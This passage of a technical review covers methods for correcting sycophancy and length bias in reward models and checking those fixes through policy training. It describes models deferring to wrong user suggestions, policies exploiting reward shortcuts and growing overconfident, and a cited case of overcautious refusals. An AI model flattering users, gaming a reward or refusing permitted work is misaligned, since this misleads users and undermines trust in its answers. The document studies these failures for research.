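Users are often right, so a user's suggestion is evidence about which answer is correct. Suppose there are 100 questions with two options each, and the user suggests the correct option 70% of the time. The reward model can identify the correct option on 60 of the questions but not on the other 40, and users are right equally often in both groups. The embedding has two coordinates, correctness and agreement. Correctness is 1 for an option the model identifies as correct, agreement is 1 for the option the user suggested, and both are otherwise 0.

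| Edit | Head (correctness, agreement) | Right on the 60 | Right on the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1.5) | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Agreement removed, α = 1 | (1, 0) | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Agreement removed, α = 0.5 | (1, 0.75) | 60 | 28 | 88 |
| Contaminated direction removed, α = 1 | (0.34, −0.14) | 60 | 12 | 72 |

The original head always gives the higher score to the answer that agrees with the user, because agreement adds more points than correctness. Full projection takes 1.5 points from every agreeing answer, whether the user is right or wrong. This corrects 18 errors on questions where the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the other 40 questions, it makes the choice random, and the model gets 8 fewer right. Half-strength projection leaves enough weight on agreement to decide those 40 questions, but not enough to outweigh correctness on the rest.

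The best weight on agreement is therefore above zero, and it depends on how often users are right. If the reward model has no other evidence, the option suggested by a user who is right 70% of the time should score ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points higher than the other option under the Bradley-Terry model. Other evidence varies in strength, so any positive weight will sometimes let a wrong suggestion outweigh weak evidence for the correct answer. Length was simpler in the math test because a longer version of a correct solution was no more correct.

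In the last row of the table, the estimated agreement direction also includes correctness. If a researcher contrasts agreeing with disagreeing answers on the 60 understood questions, the agreeing answers are also correct more often, and the average difference is (0.4, 1). Projecting it out removes about two thirds of the weight on correctness and leaves a small penalty for agreement. The reward model then gives a higher score to the answer that disagrees with the user whenever there is no other evidence.

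### Projecting agreement out of five reward models

Fein and colleagues built their direction from pairs in which only one answer repeats the user's suggestion. They projected it out at full strength and tested the reward models on four multiple-choice benchmarks.

The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, before and after projection. The wrong suggestions are for questions that the reward model answers correctly without a suggestion, and the right ones are for questions that it otherwise gets wrong. For both right and wrong suggestions, the earlier uncorrected agreement rates used only questions that the model already answered correctly, so they are not a baseline for the last column.

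| | Gives in to a wrong suggestion | Accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

A reward model that ignored suggestions would score 0% in both columns, so some loss of helpful agreement is unavoidable. But the projection removed more of the helpful agreement than of the harmful agreement. Afterward, all five models accepted correct suggestions 26% to 29% of the time, about the rate expected from picking one of four options at random, yet most still accepted many wrong ones. The projection significantly reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and in all 12 it also significantly reduced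 acceptance of correct ones.

On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, the edit made Skywork-Qwen-8B give in to wrong suggestions less often (16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%), but also accept right ones less often (16.8%, down from 57.0%). If the model answers 75% of questions correctly without help, and nothing else changes, the edit raises overall accuracy only when users are right less than about 60% of the time.

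On the math benchmark, the projection made AllenAI-Llama-8B worse however often users are right. The model gave in to wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and accepted right ones far less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%). Removing a pure preference for agreement should not make a model give in more, so the removed direction probably also contained information about correctness. Some of the remaining errors may not be deference. The test checks whether the reward model still prefers the correct option, so a switch to an option nobody suggested may also count as giving in. Random choice would produce 75% for wrong suggestions and 25% for right ones, close to DeBERTa's math results after projection (78.5% and 24.6%).

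### Can the embedding tell right agreement from wrong?

Fein and colleagues also trained a classifier on the embeddings to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one. With 0.5 as chance, the AUC was 0.491 for DeBERTa, 0.566 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 0.606 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.613 for Skywork-Llama-8B and 0.771 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For verbose and concise solutions, the AUC had been between 0.837 and 1.000. They conclude that right and wrong agreement share a direction.

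However, the two tests measure different things. The length classifier detects whether an attribute is present, while the agreement classifier has to determine whether the user is right, which is much harder. The low AUC may also understate what the embedding contains, because the classifier compares answers to different questions. A reward model only has to rank answers to the same question, and these models do that fairly well when the user makes no suggestion.

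The strongest evidence on the other side comes from language models. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared agreement with true and false claims on questions that the model could answer by itself. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (cosine 0.99). By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07, and the directions separated agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones with an AUC above 0.97.

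A single mechanism for agreement could produce this pattern. In the toy coordinates, suppose that the four combinations of right or wrong and agreeing or disagreeing are equally common. The difference of means between right agreement and everything else points along (1, 1), and for wrong agreement it points along (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, although the embedding has only one coordinate for agreement. Before the network computes which answer is correct, both would point along agreement alone, as they nearly did in the early layers.

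The main steering experiments can't rule out this simpler explanation either. Before steering, the model agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones. So even with a single shared direction, steering towards agreement could only increase agreement with false claims, and steering away from it could only reduce agreement with true ones. A harder test used questions about common misconceptions, where the model initially agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs. In that test, the direction for wrong agreement changed wrong agreement 4.5 times as much as right agreement, which is better evidence that researchers can adjust the two separately. But the two directions partly realigned from layer 30 onward, including in the final layer, which a reward head uses as its input.

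Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested the side effects of steering by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of each topic. Steering along one agree-minus-disagree direction cut agreement on sycophantic topics by 89% and agreement with correct facts by 14%, from similar starting levels. This apparent selectivity applies mainly to matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, which made up nearly all the sycophantic topics. The model hardly ever agreed with clearly false statements before steering, so the experiment could not measure a reduction there. The loss of agreement with correct facts also depended on the wording of the prompt. With a neutral prompt instead of a friendly chat, even weaker steering lowered that agreement from 100% to 70%.

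The hidden states for the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. To affect one kind without the other, an edit must therefore use a direction on which they differ, and being able to tell them apart is not enough.

The location of the edit may matter too. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions and then said they doubted the answers. Llama 3.2 abandoned 51.7% of its correct answers. Steering selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reduced this to 25.0%. Steering the layer's overall hidden state reduced it only to 44.2%, no better than random changes to the attention heads. The accuracy figures imply that the model still corrected a wrong first answer on about 11% of all questions, compared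 with 12% before the intervention, so most of the useful corrections remained. However, the researchers suggested no alternative answer when they expressed doubt, so the test did not measure whether the model would accept a good suggestion.

### Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward

In December 2024, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, reported a successful correction inside reward models. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to produce a sycophancy score S, and subtracted it from the original reward R:

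R̂ = R − λS

They set λ so that the penalty varied on average three quarters as much as the original reward among 32 comments on the same poem.

If the probe used the final embedding, with S = s·h plus a constant, the penalty would replace the head w with w − λs. It would subtract a fixed amount even from a head that gives sycophancy zero or negative weight, whereas projection removes only the head's own weight on the direction. The actual probe used activations from layer 16, in the middle of the network, where Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that right and wrong agreement may be easier to distinguish.

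The choice of labels was also more careful than a plain contrast between agreeing and disagreeing. The roughly 400 training examples came from four sets:

- opinions about language research, where any agreement counted as sycophantic
- film reviews whose sentiment the user had described, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong
- open questions that invite sycophancy, such as whether to accept that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy
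- comments on poems, where the sycophantic comment matched the user's stated opinion and the other was more neutral

Papadatos and Freedman added the film reviews because a probe trained only on opinions penalized agreement with facts as well.

The main test used UltraRM, a reward model based on Llama2-13B. The language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems after the user had said they liked or disliked the poem, and the reward was used to select one. GPT-4 judged whether the selected comment was more positive than one written without knowing the user's opinion. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the gap between the "like" and "dislike" results widened under the original reward and narrowed under the corrected reward. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, tested on 100 poems, the gap narrowed even under the original reward, and narrowed further under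 the corrected reward.

This test shows that the penalty made feedback depend less on the user's taste, but because a poem has no correct rating, it doesn't show how the penalty affects agreement with a correct answer. The probe may also have learned to favor neutral comments in general, since its training data for poems always treated the neutral comment as better. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found a similar improvement with a reward built from rubric scores. Raising the penalty on sycophancy narrowed the gap between ratings of liked and disliked texts in three models, but this comparison also doesn't account for whether the user was right.

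The minimal correction in Shapira and colleagues' theory is a more selective penalty, which subtracts points for agreement only on prompts where the user's claim is false. It needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which claims are false. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin and Fox (2026) also kept correctness separate. They trained policies on a reward with individual terms for factual correctness, suppressing agreement and three other goals, which lowered one measure of sycophancy by up to 17 points. Both methods get information about correctness from outside the direction for agreement, which the toy example suggests is necessary.

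### What HARVE counts as sycophancy

*HARVE* improved accuracy on its sycophancy category in all eight reward models, raising the average from 76.8% to 90.2%. Accuracy for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B rose from 64.76% to 89.52%. A preference for long answers can't explain the gain, because the good and flawed legal answers were nearly equal in length.

Liu and colleagues' sycophantic category combines three flaws: slanting the reasoning towards the outcome the user wants, replacing the answer with legal disclaimers, and deleting appropriate hedges. Before the edit, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the good answer higher in 74.29% of the slanted pairs and 98.57% of the disclaimer pairs, but in only 21.43% of the pairs with deleted hedges. Even if the edit had fixed every error on the other two flaws, at least 63% of the category's improvement would have to come from the pairs with deleted hedges. Deleted hedges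 were also the only flaw in this category that the edit targeted for this model.

This result mostly confirms Fein and colleagues' finding that projection can correct a preference for sounding certain. *HARVE* targeted slanted reasoning in only two reward models. In one, RM-Mistral-7B, only three pairs defined the direction, and fine-tuning did better on the category as a whole (93.8% against 87.6%). The slanted answer is also always the worse one, so an edit that penalized every answer favorable to the user could score well. Policies trained with *BiasReducer*'s edited reward were less sycophantic, but this is also hard to interpret because a single overall judgment doesn't separate tone from agreement.

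### Measurements that would decide it

These findings don't contradict each other. Papadatos and Freedman changed how feedback follows a user's taste, and *HARVE* mainly restored missing caveats. Only Fein and colleagues edited a reward model and then measured both harmful and helpful agreement with specific answers. They tried only one direction, which was built without regard to whether the user was right. That edit failed, but a better one might exist.

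A fairer test would use the labels from Papadatos and Freedman's film reviews to build new directions for the same five reward models, and compare one direction with several. The questions would fall into four groups, according to whether the user's suggestion is right and whether the reward model answers correctly without it. Each question would appear with both a right and a wrong suggestion, as in Buchan, and the answers would match in length, praise and hedging. The results would have to cover all four groups, including right suggestions on questions the model already answers correctly, because an edit could make the model worse there too.

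If removing some combination of directions made the models give in to wrong suggestions less often while still accepting right ones, the problem would be Fein and colleagues' choice of direction. If every combination reduced helpful agreement along with the harmful kind, the researchers could repeat the test with the middle-layer probe. If that also failed, the reward model probably can't detect when the user is wrong, and a correction would need that information from another source, such as a fact-checker or a reference answer.

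## Checking a remedy by training a policy on the corrected reward

Most tests of a correction score a fixed set of answers before and after the correction is applied. A policy trained on the corrected reward moves towards whatever answers now score highest, and the fixed set may contain few answers like them.

Suppose a reward rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 400 words and then stays level. A correction fitted to answers of 100 to 400 words subtracts 1 point per 100 words, which makes the reward unrelated to length in those answers. But the corrected reward scores an 800-word answer 4 points below an equally good 400-word one. A policy that writes longer answers than those in the test set would therefore face a strong length penalty that the test could not detect.

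After a correction removes one shortcut, the policy may exploit another that is correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

### Removing one feature's contribution

They describe each answer by a list of measurable features, such as length, stated confidence and sycophancy. A reward's linear reliance on these features is the set of coefficients from regressing the reward on all of them together:

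g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

Here Φ is the column of features, r is the reward and E is the average over the fixed set of answers. The coefficient for length estimates how much the reward changes per unit of length when the other listed features stay the same. The formula works only if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

The simplest correction subtracts the length term:

r′ = r − g_length · length

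On the same answers, the new reward has a length coefficient of exactly zero and the other coefficients don't change, so the correction is guaranteed to pass a regression test for length on that set. A length penalty has the same form, but the developer chooses the coefficient instead of estimating it.

The estimated length coefficient depends on the answers used to fit it. In one simulation, where the reward depended nonlinearly on length, fitting the correction to answers of typical length gave a coefficient of 1.0, and subtracting the length term lowered the optimized policy's true reward by 0.10. Fitting it to much shorter answers gave a coefficient of −1.4, and subtracting the resulting length term raised the true reward by 0.14.

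### Outcomes defined by the policy

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one optimized for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. They check whether the policies differ in true quality and whether they differ in any spurious feature other than the targeted one.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
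|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection has a narrower meaning here than in earlier sections because it applies only if the other spurious features stay the same. Substitution covers a change in those features in either direction, so a length correction that improved quality and also reduced flattery would be labeled a "contaminated" success. A developer should therefore report which way each feature moved along with the label.

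The labels also depend on which features count as spurious. In this scheme, a feature is spurious if it gives no further information about average quality on the fixed set once the prompt and the other features are known. Length often does give such information, because longer answers can contain more useful content. In those cases, the scheme treats length as relevant and doesn't count a shift towards length as substitution.

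### A length penalty in policy training

To test for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot requests. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ · tokens/100

where r came from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. At λ = 8, an answer gains 4 points for being 50 tokens shorter. Each run had 600 training steps, four sampled answers per prompt, a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

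They then measured answer length on new UltraFeedback prompts and accuracy on two sets of 1,000 questions, one from MMLU and one from TriviaQA. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while TriviaQA requires the model to write its own answer. For each TriviaQA question, the model also stated the probability that its answer was correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows means with 95% confidence intervals.

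| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
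| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers dropped after pushback | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But at λ = 8, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy dropped a correct answer when the user objected, did not change significantly.

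Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedges because hedges add words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, since projecting out a hedging direction had shown that reward models penalize hedges. But the researchers did not measure whether the reward for confidence drove the change in the policy.

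Overconfidence, the amount by which average confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 24 points without the penalty to 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that increase and higher confidence for the other 4. Without the rise in confidence, the result would be labeled overcorrection instead of substitution.

A length penalty can also reduce accuracy when the reward doesn't depend on confidence. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) discusses training on problems with known answers, where a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1 minus a small amount for each token. This simple penalty often lowers performance. The drop on TriviaQA could therefore be a direct result of rewarding brevity.

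The strength of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, possibly because of the 256-token limit. A penalty of λ = 8 overcorrected, making answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were within the uncertainty. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this unclear result to having only four seeds, which may be right.

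The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It used trivia accuracy to measure true quality, and did not assess the quality of answers to ordinary requests or count refusals. In an earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, three policies trained with the same kind of penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. That result wasn't compared with an unpenalized policy's, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

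Developers still use this kind of penalty. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe for language models, uses a linear length penalty with a Skywork reward model from the same series. The GRPO result is a good reason to measure accuracy and confidence in runs like this, though it doesn't show that Rufus-Air has the same problem.

### Why a fixed set cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set. They assume that each policy is the exact optimum of the KL objective for a given β, and that the fixed set can differ from the answers the reference policy generates.

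The proof uses four cases with the same fixed set and rewards, and therefore the same scores on that set, but different reference policies. Each answer has a length, a confidence and an accuracy, all standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. True quality is accuracy alone, while the learned reward is length + confidence + accuracy. In the fixed set, the three features are independent, every coefficient is 1, and the correction leaves confidence + accuracy.

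The policies differ. If the features of a reference policy's answers are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, optimizing a linear reward with coefficients c shifts the average features by Σc/β. Removing length changes its coefficient from 1 to 0, so compared with the policy for the original reward, average confidence changes by −cov(length, confidence)/β and average accuracy by −cov(length, accuracy)/β.

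The table uses β = 1. It reverses the original proof's sign for the covariance between length and confidence, so that confidence rises in the two cases where it changes. The proof holds with either sign.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
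| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length improves accuracy if a policy's longer answers tend to be padded and wrong, but lowers accuracy if they tend to be more careful. Researchers can't tell from the fixed set which is true, because it doesn't show how the features vary together in that policy's answers.

In this example, substitution occurs even though the reward's coefficient for confidence stays at 1 after the correction. Confidence rises because the correction removes the reward for length, and longer answers from this policy are less confident. In practice, rescaling the rewards can add to the effect. Many PPO setups divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, so if removing length reduces the spread, the remaining features get more weight.

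The outcome can, however, be identified from the two optimized policies, a measure of true quality and a list of the spurious features. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in true quality and the spurious features. The result is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure. It covers only the listed features, so a policy could still exploit one that nobody measured.

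### What fixed-set scores can still predict

The impossibility theorem shows that fixed-set scores can fail, but not how often they do, so a benchmark can still be a useful predictor, though not a guarantee. The proof assumes normal distributions and linear rewards to simplify the calculation, and real answers don't fit either assumption exactly.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models' accuracy on RewardBench with the quality of the policies optimized against them. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies, but models with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. Lamparth and colleagues give the rank correlations as 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

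Best-of-N is easier to predict partly because it uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranked every answer correctly but by tiny margins would work perfectly for best-of-N, but a policy trained on it under the KL objective would hardly change. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measured both how accurate rewards are and how much they vary among a policy's own answers.

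The match between the reward model and the policy also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predicted best-of-N results across 113 reward models, but in RLHF it was also important whether the policy and reward model came from the same model lineage. This is consistent with the theorem that one reward model can affect reference policies differently, although the finding is about reward models in general rather than corrections.

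When the fixed answers come from the reference policy, researchers can estimate the outcome without training a policy. They weight each answer by exp(r/β), normalize the weights within each prompt, and compute the weighted averages of quality and the other features. They do this for both the original and the corrected reward to get the changes in these averages that define the outcomes.

The estimate is unreliable if the optimized policy often writes answers that the reference policy rarely writes. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers scores 10 points above all the others. At β = 1, such answers would make up 69% of the optimized policy's output, but a sample of 1,000 answers from the reference policy would contain none about 90% of the time.

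### Two published corrections

Best-of-N sampling checks a remedy with less compute than policy training. Lamparth and colleagues used it to analyze the length regression of Huang and colleagues and the projection of Fein and colleagues on the same five reward models as before. The regression had nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval, but the within-prompt results varied. The table also lists length-adjusted win rates against the original reward's selections.

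| Length regression | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | 0.168 → 0.048 | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.065 → −0.138 | 0.088 → −0.228 |
| Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | 0.297 → 0.015 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 0.022 → 0.112 | −0.005 → 0.134 | −0.024 → 0.074 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |

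The penalty on long chatbot answers did not appear on math problems, where the four newer reward models rewarded longer solutions after the regression. Selection got significantly worse for two of the five models and significantly better for two others, but all the differences were small.

Even the within-prompt correlation doesn't reliably predict quality. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest length penalty but still had the best win rate. Projection brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation on AlpacaEval to −0.011, close to ideal, yet this was the model whose selected answers got worse. Where quality fell, the cause could be overcorrection or substitution, but the experiments cannot distinguish the two because they did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers.

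### Length and sycophancy move together

Substitution can occur only if the features are correlated in the policy's answers. To test whether length and sycophancy are correlated, Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, and an AI judge labeled whether each response endorsed the poster's behavior.

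Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement. The models also gave separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault. When a model's verdict sided with the post's author, its response was only 15 characters shorter on average, and the interval included zero. The link between length and sycophancy depends on how researchers measure sycophancy.

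Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy came to show more of both. These correlations mean that a policy penalized for one bias could exploit the other instead, but they don't show that this happens. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, although that test measured giving in to pushback rather than endorsing bad behavior.

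### What published remedies measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on mitigating biases in preference learning, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, including the two whose corrections were retested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better policies or better selected answers but did not measure a full set of other spurious features. *ODIN* is in this group because it compared policies at equal length without tracking confidence or sycophancy. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on policy quality.

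The remedies may still have worked, since a feature that wasn't measured may not have changed. The standard is also demanding, because it requires every listed feature to stay the same within the margin of error. The most important omission is confidence, which none of the 30 works measured in the policy's answers. *BiasReducer*, which is not in the survey, came closer to the standard. It trained two policies and recorded quality, length and sycophancy, but it also did not measure confidence or check answers against known solutions.

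### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues with the problems found in the experiments above.

1. **Decide what to measure.** Before training, list the spurious features and choose tasks with known answers. Include open-ended questions, because multiple-choice accuracy alone would have missed the damage in the GRPO experiment.
2. **Choose at least two reference policies.** They should come from different model families, with at least one unrelated to the reward model.
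3. **Run best-of-N with both rewards.** Give the original and the corrected reward the same candidate answers, and increase N to see whether any problem grows with selection pressure.
4. **Train a policy on each reward.** Short PPO or GRPO runs are enough to start with, using the same settings and several seeds. Training can reveal problems that best-of-N misses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), PPO policies moved further from the starting model than best-of-N did at the same average reward.
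5. **Record the scale of the rewards.** Compare their standard deviation before and after the correction, along with each policy's KL divergence from its reference. A correction that shrinks the rewards also weakens optimization, which can look like an improvement.
6. **Measure correctness directly.** Check answers against known solutions. For open-ended requests, use people or a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward.
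7. **Report length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness.** Compare stated confidence with accuracy, and test sycophancy with both right and wrong suggestions from the user. Counting refusals is also useful.
8. **If quality does not improve, try weaker corrections.** If a partial correction beats the original reward, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removes useful information, and changing its strength won't help.

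This check requires several training runs with different seeds. With a penalty of λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29% to 52% even with four runs and 1,000 questions, so a single run could have shown almost no harm or a much larger drop.

The results can suggest where a correction went wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation with length is near zero, but within-prompt correlation is not | The correction was fitted to differences between prompts | Subtract each prompt's averages before fitting |
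| Answers get shorter, correctness falls and confidence rises | Substitution, or a direct cost of brevity together with a small rise in confidence | Use a weaker penalty and test whether the reward favors confidence at equal length |
| Correctness falls and the other measured features stay the same | Overcorrection, or a shift to an unmeasured feature | Try partial corrections and measure more features |
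| Correctness improves, but sycophancy or confidence also rises | Contaminated success | Correct the second feature too, then repeat all the measurements |
| The policy barely changes | It was not exploiting the feature, or the correction shrank the rewards | Compare reward scales and adjust β |
| Best-of-N improves, but the trained policy gets worse | Training reached answers that the reference policy rarely writes, or the reward scale is wrong | Inspect answers from late in training and vary β |
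| One reference policy improves and another gets worse | The features are correlated differently in their answers | Fit and test the correction separately for each policy |
| The old length direction has no weight, but answers still grow | The reward model rebuilt the feature along another direction during its own training | Find the direction again in the finished reward model |
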